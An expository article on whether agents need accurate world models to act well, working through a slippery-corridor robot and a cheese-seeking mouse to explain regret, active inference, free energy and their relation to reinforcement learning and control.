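# Whether competent action requires an accurate world model, in AI systems and active-inference agents

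## What are a world model, an accurate model and competent action?

A world model is an approximation of how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions. The agent may be an animal, a robot, or a program such as a language model that operates a web browser. Since the 1940s, psychologists, engineers and AI researchers have argued about whether an agent needs such a model to act well and, if so, how accurate the model must be. This matters in practice because models of real surroundings are hard to learn, and errors in a model can spoil the plans an agent makes with it. The question arises in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding them; control theory, which computes good actions from a description of the system; and active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes agents that act to keep their observations unsurprising.

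Researchers use "world model" loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, notes that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its generated images look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher judges it by whether it improves performance on a task. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) applies the term to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. A narrower usage works better for questions about action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to models that predict what will happen next under each possible action, excluding internal maps that record only the current state.

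### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor of eight tiles, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right, with a charging dock on tile 8. The robot starts on tile 5. Its *state* is the tile it stands on, and its two *actions* are to drive one tile left or one tile right. Seven of the tiles are dry, and the robot always moves as commanded on them. Tile 6 is slippery, and the wheels grip there with probability 1/4. Otherwise they spin and the robot stays put.

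The *transition function* gives the true probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. In the corridor, P(7 | 6, right) = 1/4, P(6 | 6, right) = 3/4 and P(6 | 5, right) = 1. A world model is any approximation of this function, good or bad.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it receives one, to an action. "Always drive right" is a policy, and so is a large neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. Zhu lets the policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and notes that history can help even when the agent sees the state perfectly, because past transitions are evidence about how the environment works. For example, a robot that has spun its wheels on tile 6 three times has evidence that its wheels tend to slip there, which it couldn't get from the tile number alone.

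To score policies we need a *reward*, a number the agent receives for certain outcomes. Suppose the robot receives 1 when it reaches the dock, and each step it takes multiplies the value of that reward by a *discount factor* of 0.9, so that arriving sooner is better. If the whole floor were dry, the robot would reach the dock from tile 5 in three steps, and the discounted reward would be 0.9³, or 0.729. On the real floor we have to average over the possible delays. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from tile s under the policy of always driving right. Then V(7) = 0.9, and V(6) = 0.9 × [¼ V(7) + ¾ V(6)], so V(6) is about 0.623. V(5) = 0.9 × V(6), or about 0.561.

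No policy can do better than that, since the only way to the dock leads across tile 6. *Regret* is the difference between what the best possible policy would achieve and what the agent achieves. A robot that always drives right has a regret of zero, while one that always drives left has a regret of 0.561 because it never docks. Richens and colleagues use a relative measure, the failure rate, which they describe as analogous to regret. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 reaches each goal with at least 90 per cent of the best achievable probability.

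So far the robot has always known where it is. Suppose instead that the tiles look alike and the robot cannot feel its wheels spin, though it does hear a click on reaching the dock. This is *partial observability*, meaning that the observations no longer determine the state. The robot can still maintain a *belief state*, a probability distribution over hidden states given everything it has observed and done. For example, if it starts on tile 6 and drives right once, it is on tile 7 with probability 1/4 and still on tile 6 with probability 3/4. It then drives right again and hears no click, which rules out the dock. Rescaling the remaining probabilities again gives 1/4 for tile 7 and 3/4 for tile 6. Every step of this calculation uses the world model. If the model treated tile 6 as dry, the belief state would put the robot on tile 7 with certainty after the first command, and silence after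 the second would have probability zero.

### What it means to have a model

Engineers can build a model into an agent as a separate part. The corridor robot might have a table of transition probabilities and a planning program that simulates sequences of left and right moves, compares the results and carries out the best one. The engineers can read the table's entry for tile 6 and correct it. This is the plainest sense in which an agent has a world model, and "model-based" in reinforcement learning usually refers to this kind of model.

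A neural network trained by trial and error has no such table, but its activations, the numbers its units compute on the way from input to action, may still hold information about the corridor. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from those numbers whether the next tile is slippery. A successful prediction doesn't show that the agent uses the information. Richens and colleagues add that such methods can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two combined.

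The robot's behaviour can also carry this information. Suppose the robot has a new goal, to reach either end of the corridor, and gets a reward of 1 at tile 1 or tile 8. The left end is four dry steps away, so it is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656. Going right is worth more only if the wheels grip on tile 6 with a probability above roughly 0.47. An observer who knows that the robot chooses well and sees it turn left can infer, without looking inside the robot, that this probability is below roughly 0.47. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem based on this kind of inference, for agents that succeed at many goals. Such an inference recovers knowledge that is encoded in the policy and that the agent may or may not use for planning.

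Some models exist only in an observer's description. Representation theorems, such as the one by the statistician Leonard Savage, show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it maximised expected utility under some set of beliefs. Those beliefs need not match the agent's surroundings or correspond to anything inside it. Richens and colleagues give the example of a policy that picks every action at random. An observer may be able to fit a world model and a utility function to it, but generating random actions requires no knowledge of the world. An ascribed model of this kind only has to fit the agent's choices, whereas the observer at tile 5 learned a fact about the floor from the left turn.

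### What it means for a model to be accurate

One can require a model to have a small error on every transition. Richens and colleagues define a world model this way, requiring that for every state, action and next state, the model's probability differs from the true one by at most some number ε. This bound is strict in that it covers even tiles the robot never enters, but it is more lenient about rare events. If some tile had a 1-in-200 chance of permanently jamming a wheel, a model that left out jams would be off by only 0.005 there, even though a jam is the one event that could strand the robot.

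Accuracy on the states that the agent visits is easier to achieve. A model might be right about tile 6 but wrongly treat tile 2 as equally slippery. Its error on tile 2 is 0.75, because it gives a probability of 1/4 where the true probability is 1. A robot that only travels between tile 5 and the dock never touches tile 2, so its predictions stay accurate on every trip. Models that agents learn from their own experience tend to be accurate mainly where the agent goes, because that is where the data come from. Chu and colleagues consider this a benefit, since the agent's experience improves the model in the "decision-critical regions" of the environment. But a new goal can take the agent to other states, where the model may be wrong.

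A model can also be wrong about places the agent visits constantly and still be correct on everything that affects its choices. Suppose the robot's model treats every tile as dry. On each trip to the dock it mispredicts tile 6, again by 0.75, and it overestimates the value of the trip at 0.729 when the true figure is 0.561. It still drives right, which is the best action. Conversely, a small error can lead to the wrong choice. If the true chance of grip on tile 6 were 0.45 and the model had it at 0.50, a robot free to choose either end would turn right when it should turn left, although the regret would be under 0.01 because the two routes are so close in value.

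Correct causal structure is a further requirement, because a model can have correct transition probabilities without it. Suppose a pipe above tile 6 drips on some days, and a lamp on the wall comes on whenever the floor there is wet. The robot's camera picks up the lamp but not the water. In one model, the water turns on the lamp. In another, the lamp makes the floor slippery. As long as nobody interferes, lamp and water always go together, so the two models give identical predictions for every action the robot can take. But if a caretaker removes the bulb on a wet day, the floor stays slippery in the first model and becomes safe in the second. Richens and colleagues make the general point that, when two variables belong to the same state of the environment, almost any set of transition probabilities is compatible with either one influencing the other.

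### What it means to be competent

The corridor robot can be good at one task, reaching the dock from tile 5. It can be good at many goals in the same corridor, including ones it never practised, such as reaching whichever end is quicker. Or it can remain good when the corridor changes because a caretaker removes a bulb or the leak moves to another tile. Zhu makes a similar separation mathematically, using one symbol for the task and another for the environment, and asks for a policy with high expected reward across tasks and environments. Richens and colleagues distinguish task generalisation from domain generalisation, and observe that only domain generalisation requires an agent to know which way influence runs between variables such as the water and the lamp.

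The table shows the regret for each model of the corridor under each of these forms of competence. Each of the four robots plans perfectly using its own model and never revises it. All start on tile 5 on a day when tile 6 is wet and the lamp has come on.

| The robot's model | Reach the dock on tile 8 | Reach either end | Reach either end, bulb removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True in every respect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
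| The lamp makes the floor slippery | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Tile 2 is slippery as well | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Every tile is dry | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

The four robots reach the dock equally well, but two of them make a mistake when given the new goal. The robot with the dry-floor model turns right because it expects tile 6 to be easy to cross. The robot with the imaginary wet patch on tile 2 turns right because it overestimates the difficulty of going left. The mistake sets both robots back equally, so we can't tell from their results on this goal which model error caused it. The error in the model with the reversed lamp does no harm until someone interferes with the lamp.

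The corridor was designed to illustrate a point, so it proves little about animals or language models. How often real tasks resemble the first column or the last is an empirical question.

### The world as its own model, and the model in the head

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made the best-known case against inner models in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He criticised the standard robot design of the time, in which a vision system builds a description of the scene and a planner reasons over it. Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. He had explained why in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), where he argued that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so "the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough". Richens and colleagues summarise his view as holding that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from agents interacting with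 their surroundings through loops of perception and action, without needing to learn explicit representations.

His robots gave the slogan some support. The first, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, added the forces up and moved in the resulting direction. It would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away without hitting anything. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects while keeping a short distance from them, and Brooks reports that their whole control program fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. A corridor robot built this way would store no value for the grip on tile 6. It would head for the dock and keep driving whenever its wheels spun.

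The opposing view is older. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that the nervous system models external events because a model lets the organism try out alternatives with little effort. Designers tested a model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank, and engineers can compare bridge designs by calculation instead of building each one and sending a train over it. The robot at tile 5 is in a similar position when it may go to either end. It can find out about the grip on tile 6 by driving there, but that takes a step, and coming back takes at least one more.

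Kirsh (1991), a critic of Brooks, agreed with him in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning. People can finish a jigsaw, for example, by letting the shapes of the pieces and the half-built picture determine where each piece goes. But Kirsh thought that this had a limit, and that certain kinds of perception, learning and control either need concepts or become much simpler with them. Needing concepts is a weaker requirement than needing a world model, since on Kirsh's account recalling similar cases and reasoning by analogy need concepts but not a worked-out model of the world.

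Richens and colleagues write that agents with no built-in model have largely borne out Brooks's view by handling a wide range of tasks, but they also cite mounting evidence that such agents learn implicit models during training. The two findings are compatible because the agents have no separate model component, while the evidence for implicit models comes from their activations and behaviour. Brooks himself rejected a central, explicit description of the world, but he let individual layers of a robot's control system extract the few aspects of the world relevant to their tasks.

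## How does an agent that minimises surprise choose its actions?

Active inference follows Craik rather than Brooks, since it gives the agent an explicit model and derives both perception and action from it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it as a theory of the brain, and roboticists have since used it to control machines. The agent tries to make its observations probable under its own model. It can do this by making the model more accurate or by acting to change what it observes, which does not itself improve the model.

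### Surprise and free energy

Every morning an experimenter puts cheese in one of two boxes, and a mouse sitting in front of them cannot see which. The mouse can sniff the left box, which smells of cheese with probability 0.8 if it holds the cheese and 0.2 if it doesn't.

The *generative process* is what produces the mouse's observations, here the experimenter, the cheese and the air. The *generative model* is the mouse's own joint probability model P(o, s) of observations o and hidden states s. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) splits this model into a prior P(s), how likely each hidden state is beforehand, and a likelihood P(o | s), how likely each observation is given a hidden state. An agent that acts over time also needs transition probabilities, which are its world model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) treats them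 as a learned approximation of the environment's true transition function. For now, suppose that the mouse's model is correct and that the two boxes are equally likely to be the stocked one.

*Surprise* is the negative natural logarithm of an observation's probability under the agent's model, −ln P(o), measured in nats. The mouse's model gives the smell of cheese a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprise is 0.693 nats. A certain observation has a surprise of zero. An observation that the model rules out has infinite surprise, as hearing no click would have had for the corridor robot with the dry-floor model.

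To compute surprise, an agent has to add up the contributions of every hidden state that could have produced the observation. The mouse has two states to consider, but a robot with a camera has far too many. The agent therefore works with an approximate belief state, Q(s), which it can adjust, and minimises the *variational free energy*:

F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(o, s)]

The joint probability P(o, s) equals P(s | o) × P(o), where P(s | o) is the exact posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Substituting this splits the free energy into two parts:

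F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s | o)] − ln P(o)

Free energy is the sum of two parts. The first is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the agent's belief and the exact posterior, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. The second is the surprise. Because the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are the same, free energy is never lower than surprise, and the two are equal when the belief is exact.

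After the smell, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.8 that the left box is the stocked one. If the mouse adopts that belief, its free energy is 0.8 ln (0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln (0.2/0.1), or 0.693. If it ignores the smell and leaves its belief at 0.5, its free energy is 0.5 ln (0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.1), or 0.916. The difference of 0.223 is the divergence. Revising the belief cannot bring free energy below 0.693. Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling active inference*, make the general point that updating beliefs only estimates how surprising the observations are. To lower the surprise itself, an agent has to act and get different observations.

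### Acting to cancel prediction errors

The simplest surprise-minimising agents act from moment to moment without planning. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that runs in continuous time. If the agent treats its uncertainty as Gaussian (bell-shaped), free energy reduces, apart from some extra terms, to a sum of squared prediction errors. One error is the gap between the actual sensor readings and those predicted from the agent's estimate of its own state. The other is the gap between how that estimate is changing and how the model expects it to change. The agent weights each squared error by its *precision*, the inverse of its variance, so errors from a reliable source count for more. It then adjusts its estimate and its motor commands together, each in the direction that reduces the sum.

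The goal is part of the model's dynamics, so the agent expects its state to move towards the goal. For example, a robot arm's joint is at 20° and its goal is 50°. The second error is simplified here to the distance between the estimated angle and 50°. With equal precisions, the estimate that minimises the sum is 35°. The sensor therefore reads 15° less than predicted, and the motor turns the joint upwards to close the gap. The estimate rises with the joint, and both errors reach zero at 50°. The estimate starts at 47° if the goal has nine times the precision of the sensor, and at 23° if the sensor has nine times the precision of the goal.

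In this scheme the arm moves because its estimated angle is wrong in the direction of 50°. An accurate estimate of 20° would leave no sensory error for the motor to cancel. The controller needs correct information about how a motor command changes the sensed angle, though it doesn't need to forecast the arm's path. If it had the sign of that relationship wrong, it would drive the arm away from 50°. Lanillos and colleagues note that the original formulations leave action out of the generative model, and that researchers have found various ways to supply the link between action and sensation.

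An agent that only corrects its current errors does badly when the consequences of an action come much later. Lanillos and colleagues explain that the continuous-time models used in practice capture only smooth, local changes. For longer tasks, researchers usually divide time into steps and have the agent compare plans.

### Planning with expected free energy

A plan is a sequence of actions. (Many active-inference papers call this a policy, although a fixed sequence does not respond to what the agent observes.) The agent cannot compute the free energy of observations it has not yet made, so it averages over the observations it predicts. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the most common form of this *expected free energy*:

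G = −E[ln P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s))]

E is the average over the observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan. P̃(o) is the *preference distribution*, which gives high probability to the observations the agent wants. The average of ln P̃(o) is the plan's *pragmatic value*. KL is the divergence defined above, here of the agent's belief after an observation from its belief before. Its average is the *epistemic value*, the amount the agent expects to learn. A good plan has a low G because it is expected to bring preferred observations, information, or both.

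Suppose the mouse hasn't sniffed yet and can either reach into one of the boxes or use a turn to read a card that names the stocked box. The stocked box yields cheese with probability 0.8, and the other yields leftovers from an earlier day with probability 0.2. The mouse looks one move ahead and chooses again after each observation. Its preference distribution gives cheese a probability of 0.6 and no cheese 0.4, and it has no preference about what the card shows.

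If the mouse reaches into a box now, it expects cheese half the time, so the pragmatic value is 0.5 ln 0.6 + 0.5 ln 0.4, or −0.714. It also learns something about which box was stocked from whether it finds cheese, and this information is worth 0.193 nats. If it reads the card instead, it goes without cheese this turn, for a pragmatic value of ln 0.4, or −0.916, but it learns for certain which box was stocked, which is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The table gives the totals for this mouse and for one with a stronger preference for cheese.

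| Preference for cheese | Move | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Reach into a box | −0.714 | 0.193 | 0.521 |
| 0.6 | Read the card | −0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| 0.9 | Reach into a box | −1.204 | 0.193 | 1.011 |
| 0.9 | Read the card | −2.303 | 0.693 | 1.609 |

The first mouse reads the card. It then has nothing left to learn about the boxes. Reaching into the stocked one now has the lowest expected free energy, 0.592, compared with 0.916 for reading the card again. The second mouse reaches at once. The choice changes at a cheese preference of about 0.73.

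Active-inference agents usually turn these scores into probabilities proportional to e^(−G). For the first mouse, this gives the card a probability of 0.40 and each box 0.30. The mouse reads the card if it takes the most probable action, but if it samples from these probabilities, it will choose one of the boxes more often than the card.

Both values depend on the mouse's model. If someone had shuffled the cards, the mouse would still expect to gain 0.693 nats but would learn nothing. The epistemic term also doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information. If the mouse's hidden states included the colour of the experimenter's socks, a card showing that colour could score as well as the card about the cheese. Wei warns that the epistemic term can distract an agent from collecting reward. He also compares this way of scoring plans with the best possible use of information, but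 that comparison belongs with reinforcement learning.

### Preferences as predictions

The preference distribution has the form of a prediction. Tschantz and colleagues give the example of a blood temperature of 37°C, which the model treats as probable because the animal needs it. Lanillos and colleagues call this a "biased generative model" because it assigns higher probability to the observations the agent prefers. Sajid and colleagues show that utilities can be converted into preference probabilities by exponentiating the utility of each outcome and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. A preference of 0.9 for cheese and 0.1 for no cheese therefore means that cheese is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, units of utility more than no cheese.

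The difference between a goal and a forecast matters when we ask whether an active-inference agent has an accurate model, because only the forecast can be accurate or inaccurate in the ordinary sense. The second mouse's forecast for reaching into a box is 0.5, so its 0.9 is a goal rather than a mistaken forecast. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, separate goals from forecasts by making the goal distribution fixed and independent of sensory input. The arm's controller doesn't separate them, because the pull towards 50° is part of the dynamics it uses to estimate its own position.

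The choice of preferences also affects what the agent learns about the world. Torresan and colleagues placed agents in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid, with the bottom right corner as the goal. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did. Some agents had a preferred tile for every time step, forming a trail to the goal, while others had only the final goal. They trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes. All ten agents that had a trail and concentrated their preference on a single tile at each step reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents without a trail failed more often, but they eventually found all six shortest routes and learned more about the effects of their actions. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route. The experiment didn't test this, because the grid had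 no obstacles, but it does show that the agents most reliable at the task need not have the best model of what their actions do.

### Why low surprise does not make a model true

There is another way to write free energy, and it shows what the agent trades off when it revises a belief:

F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s)) − E[ln P(o | s)]

The average is now over the agent's belief. The first term, *complexity*, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second, *accuracy*, measures how well the belief explains the observation. When the mouse moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.8 after the smell, complexity rises from zero to 0.193, while accuracy improves from −0.916 to −0.500. The move is worthwhile because accuracy rises by more than complexity does.

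The same trade-off applies to whole models. Suppose that the experimenter really stocks the left box on 60 per cent of mornings, so the mouse was wrong to give the boxes equal odds. A second mouse treats the frequency as unknown and starts by considering every value from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. Both mice find out each evening where the cheese was, and in ten days it is in the left box six times. The total surprise is 6.93 nats for the first mouse and 7.75 for the second. The second mouse's model allows for the true frequency, but its total is higher because it also allows for many frequencies that fit the data badly. More data reverses the result. After 200 days, with the cheese in the left box on 120 of them, the totals are 138.6 nats for the first mouse and 137.0 for the second.

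More data doesn't always correct an agent's model. The two models of the lamp and the wet floor in the corridor assign the same probability to everything the robot can observe, so its observations are equally surprising under both as long as nobody touches the bulb. An agent's observations also don't correct its model of places it never goes, such as tile 2 for a robot that only drives to the dock.

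Action can also make a false prediction come true, as with the arm that started at 20° but estimated 35°. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that agents need such predictions. For example, an animal in a famine keeps predicting adequate blood glucose, and the mismatch with its actual level drives it to forage. They add that this optimism must stay realistic enough, because an agent that expects too much will soon be disappointed and lose confidence in its predictions.

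### The dark-room objection

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that an agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. The paper presents a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, who speaks for Friston, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. An agent whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 has 4.6 nats of surprise every time it looks around the room, even though its observations hardly vary and so have low entropy. It can reduce its surprise by leaving. An animal that evolved in caves would stay, because darkness would not surprise it.

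In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone argued that this reply makes behaviour too easy to explain. Their target was predictive processing, the broader theory that the mind's core aim is to minimise prediction error. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, one can explain any behaviour by positing a suitable prediction. Sun and Firestone also asked why a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink should go and find water when it could drop the prediction instead. Making the prediction unrevisable doesn't work well, because people who are fasting or on hunger strike do revise it.

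Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that an agent acts on predictions it holds with high confidence, or precision, and revises the others. Learning can shift that confidence. In a hunger striker, for example, social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained more precision than signals from the body. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, instead use expected free energy to explain the choice. An agent that looks ahead has a reason to explore, even if exploring raises its prediction error for a while, because the information it gains will reduce its errors later.

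Sun and Firestone object in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that a prediction is only optimistic relative to what someone wants, so explaining action by optimistic predictions brings desires back under another name. They also argue that pessimistic predictions are a problem. A person who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash to prevent it, yet an agent driven to fulfil its predictions should drink more. They question explanations based on exploration too, asking how far ahead the agent should look and why a terminally ill patient would take a long-awaited trip that can have little predictive benefit.

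These objections are serious for a psychological theory meant to explain action without desires. They have less force against the mouse's planner, which keeps its forecast and its preferences in separate distributions. Forecasting that a box is probably empty gives the planner no incentive to make it empty. An engineer who fills in the preference distribution is explicitly supplying the agent's desires. The dark-room problem then becomes a practical one for the engineer, because an agent with flat preferences and nothing left to learn has no reason to leave the room.

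### The free energy principle

The dispute about dark rooms often confuses two separate ideas. One, the *free energy principle*, is a claim about every system that maintains itself. Schwartenbeck and colleagues argue that an organism must keep its physical states within certain bounds to stay alive, and that under some statistical assumptions this amounts to keeping its average surprise low over the long run. In the 2012 dialogue, the physicist compares this to natural selection, where surviving organisms are fit and fit organisms survive. He says the tautology is deliberate and calls the principle "just a characterization of biological systems that exist". Seth and colleagues likewise describe it as a framework, not a testable hypothesis. Sun and Firestone reply that one can still ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain.

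To build an active-inference agent, a designer chooses the hidden states, the likelihoods, the preferences and how far ahead the agent plans, and either supplies the transition probabilities or lets the agent learn them. These are engineering choices, so if the agent fails at its task, that is evidence against the design but not against the free energy principle. Similarly, a robot that succeeds doesn't show that bacteria minimise free energy.

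The physicist in the dialogue also says that, under the principle, an agent becomes an optimal, if approximate, model of its environment. But "optimal" here means minimising surprise, and the mouse with the wrong odds had the lower surprise for the first ten days. An engineer therefore can't use the principle to limit how far a successful agent's transition probabilities may be from the true ones.

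## How does active inference relate to reinforcement learning and model-based control?

Like an ordinary planner that maximises reward, the mouse's planner predicts what each action will lead to, scores the predictions and chooses an action. Active inference uses a different score, which counts information as well as preferred observations, and its standard version looks ahead in a more limited way. Whether these differences lead to better actions depends on which planner it is compared with.

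### Where the model enters

*Model-free* reinforcement learning needs no transition probabilities. A model-free corridor robot would estimate how good each action is on each tile. After every step, it would move the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the tile it reached. After enough trips, its value for driving right from tile 5 settles near 0.561, although the robot never stores the 1/4 chance of grip on which that value depends. If someone moves the dock, the robot has to learn new values by driving around.

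*Model-based* reinforcement learning estimates the transition function from experience and plans with the estimate. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that many such algorithms share. The agent fits its model to the transitions it has seen, uses the model to evaluate its current policy, improves the policy and starts again. A robot that has learned a model of the floor this way can replan when the dock is moved, because the floor hasn't changed.

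In classical model-based control, an engineer usually supplies the model. A state estimator, such as a Kalman filter, combines the model's predictions with sensor readings to estimate the system's state, and a controller computes commands from that estimate. If the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, the engineer can design the two parts separately and the combination is still optimal. Acting to gain information then has no benefit, because the commands don't affect how accurate the estimate will be.

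*Control as inference* treats choosing actions as a probability problem. The designer adds an imaginary observation, "success", which is more probable when the reward is high. The agent then works out which actions are probable given success. This lets engineers use inference algorithms for control, but assuming success can distort the agent's forecasts.

| Approach | What the agent optimises | What it has to know or learn | How it treats information |
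|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free reinforcement learning | Expected reward | The values of actions, or a policy | The designer adds an exploration rule |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | Expected reward | Transition probabilities and rewards | Depends on the planner |
| Estimator plus controller | Expected cost | Dynamics and sensor noise | Tracks the state but usually doesn't act to learn |
| Control as inference | Probability of actions given success | Transition probabilities and rewards | No value unless the designer adds one |
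| Active inference | Expected free energy | A generative model and preferences | Adds expected information to the score |

### Counting on luck

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) discusses a known problem with control as inference, which is that conditioning on a goal biases the agent's predictions towards favourable outcomes. For example, if the corridor robot is on tile 6 and assumes that it will dock in two steps, it has to infer that its wheels will grip at once, although the true chance of that is 1/4.

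This can lead to bad choices even when the model is correct. Suppose the mouse can take a crumb worth 0.6 or reach into a box that half the time holds cheese worth 1 and is otherwise empty. The crumb is better, because the box is worth only 0.5 on average. But if the probability of success is proportional to e^(5 × reward), the crumb scores e³, or 20.1, and the box scores ½e⁵ + ½, or 74.7. If the mouse had no prior preference, inference gives the box a probability of 0.79. The chance of cheese dominates because the calculation exponentiates the reward before averaging it.

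Nuijten and colleagues adopt a correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. It adds a term for the agent's uncertainty about its own actions and penalises plans that rely on luck. With this correction, planning by inference amounts to maximising expected reward, but the agent still has no separate reason to seek information.

### The price of information

The *Bayes-optimal policy* has the highest expected reward under the agent's own prior and model. Information has value under this policy without a bonus, because an agent that knows more can choose better later. Wei asks how closely planning with expected free energy approximates this policy, and rewrites both approaches as decision problems in which the state is the agent's belief state. The Bayes-optimal planner accounts for how each possible observation would change its beliefs. The standard active-inference planner predicts future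 states as if it would make no more observations, and it receives a reward for information to make up for this.

Suppose the mouse has two turns, and the experimenter clears the table as soon as the mouse reaches into a box. If it reaches immediately, it finds cheese with probability 0.5. If it reads the card first, it finds cheese on the second turn with probability 0.8, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with a discount factor of 0.9. A planner that ignores future observations doesn't account for what the mouse would learn from the card. It values reading first at only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it chooses to reach immediately.

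The information reward changes this decision. For the mouse with a cheese preference of 0.9, cheese is worth 2.2 nats. Reaching immediately scores 1.10 for the cheese and 0.19 for what the mouse learns, or 1.29 in total. Reading first scores 0.69 for the card plus 0.9 × 1.29, or 1.86. Now that it plans two moves ahead, this mouse reads the card, as the Bayes-optimal policy would.

Reading the card is worth 0.69 nats, however much the cheese is worth. If the cheese were worth more than about 13.5 nats, the mouse would reach immediately, even though reading first would still give it a better chance of getting the cheese.

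Wei proves limits on the regret of planners with and without the information reward. Both update their beliefs after real observations, although neither anticipates this when it plans:

Regret without the information reward ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1)γRI/(1 − γ)²

Regret with the information reward ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (C + 1)γRI/(1 − γ)² − (C + 1)I/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and I is the average information gained per step under the Bayes-optimal policy. C limits how much more often a planner reaches a given combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal policy does. ε measures how much worse the Bayes-optimal policy's actions are under the values of the planner that gets no information reward. When γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the information reward reduces the middle term by one-ninth.

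The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must know the true model. Its preferences must be strong enough that, on average, a new observation raises pragmatic value by more than it reduces the information left to gain. The active-inference planner must do at least as well as the other planner on the quantity ε. Every action that the planners or the Bayes-optimal policy take must also bring at least 2 nats of expected information. The mouse has only 0.69 nats to learn about the boxes, too few for even one such action. A robot that could be on any of the eight tiles has 2.08, enough for only about one. Wei adopts the 2-nat requirement partly for mathematical convenience, and he notes that in many problems the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which the planners behave almost identically. The theorem compares worst-case limits on regret, so it doesn't prove that the information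 reward lowers regret in any particular problem.

### When active inference maximises reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) give conditions under which an active-inference agent collects as much reward as possible. The agent must know the transition probabilities and the rewards, infer hidden states exactly and plan over a finite number of steps. Its preferences must also put all the probability on the most rewarding states. The plan with the lowest expected free energy then has the highest expected reward of any fixed sequence of actions. If several plans tie and the agent can see the state, it chooses the one with the highest entropy over future states.

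The best fixed sequence of actions may be worse than a policy that responds to events. Suppose a robot can take a lift that stops at either of two floors with equal probability. The dock is to the left of the lift on one floor and to the right on the other. The robot could instead take the stairs to a dock that works 70 per cent of the time. "Lift, then left" and "lift, then right" each succeed half the time, so a planner that compares fixed sequences chooses the stairs. A planner that accounts for what the robot will see when the doors open chooses the lift, and the robot always docks.

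For this reason, Da Costa and colleagues find that the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximise reward only when it plans one step ahead. A newer scheme, *sophisticated inference*, works backwards from the last step and assumes the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. Under the same conditions, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps, because it is then equivalent to backward induction, a standard method in control theory.

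Sophisticated inference can collect too much information when its preferences are less extreme. Wei points out that its planner already accounts for how observations will improve its choices, but is also rewarded for gaining information. Strengthening the preferences makes this reward less important, and it vanishes in the limit that Da Costa and colleagues study, where active inference is optimal because it reduces to ordinary reward maximisation.

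### What the information terms add

Some researchers have tried to derive planning by expected free energy from the variational free energy that an agent minimises in perception. Nuijten and colleagues show which extra terms this requires. Minimising free energy with preferences built into the model produces plans that assume chance events will turn out well. The correction described above turns this into reward maximisation. Further terms reward the agent for expected information and penalise it for ambiguous observations, and only the full set gives planning by expected free energy. The agent's world model can stay the same throughout, because the added terms contain everything specific to active inference.

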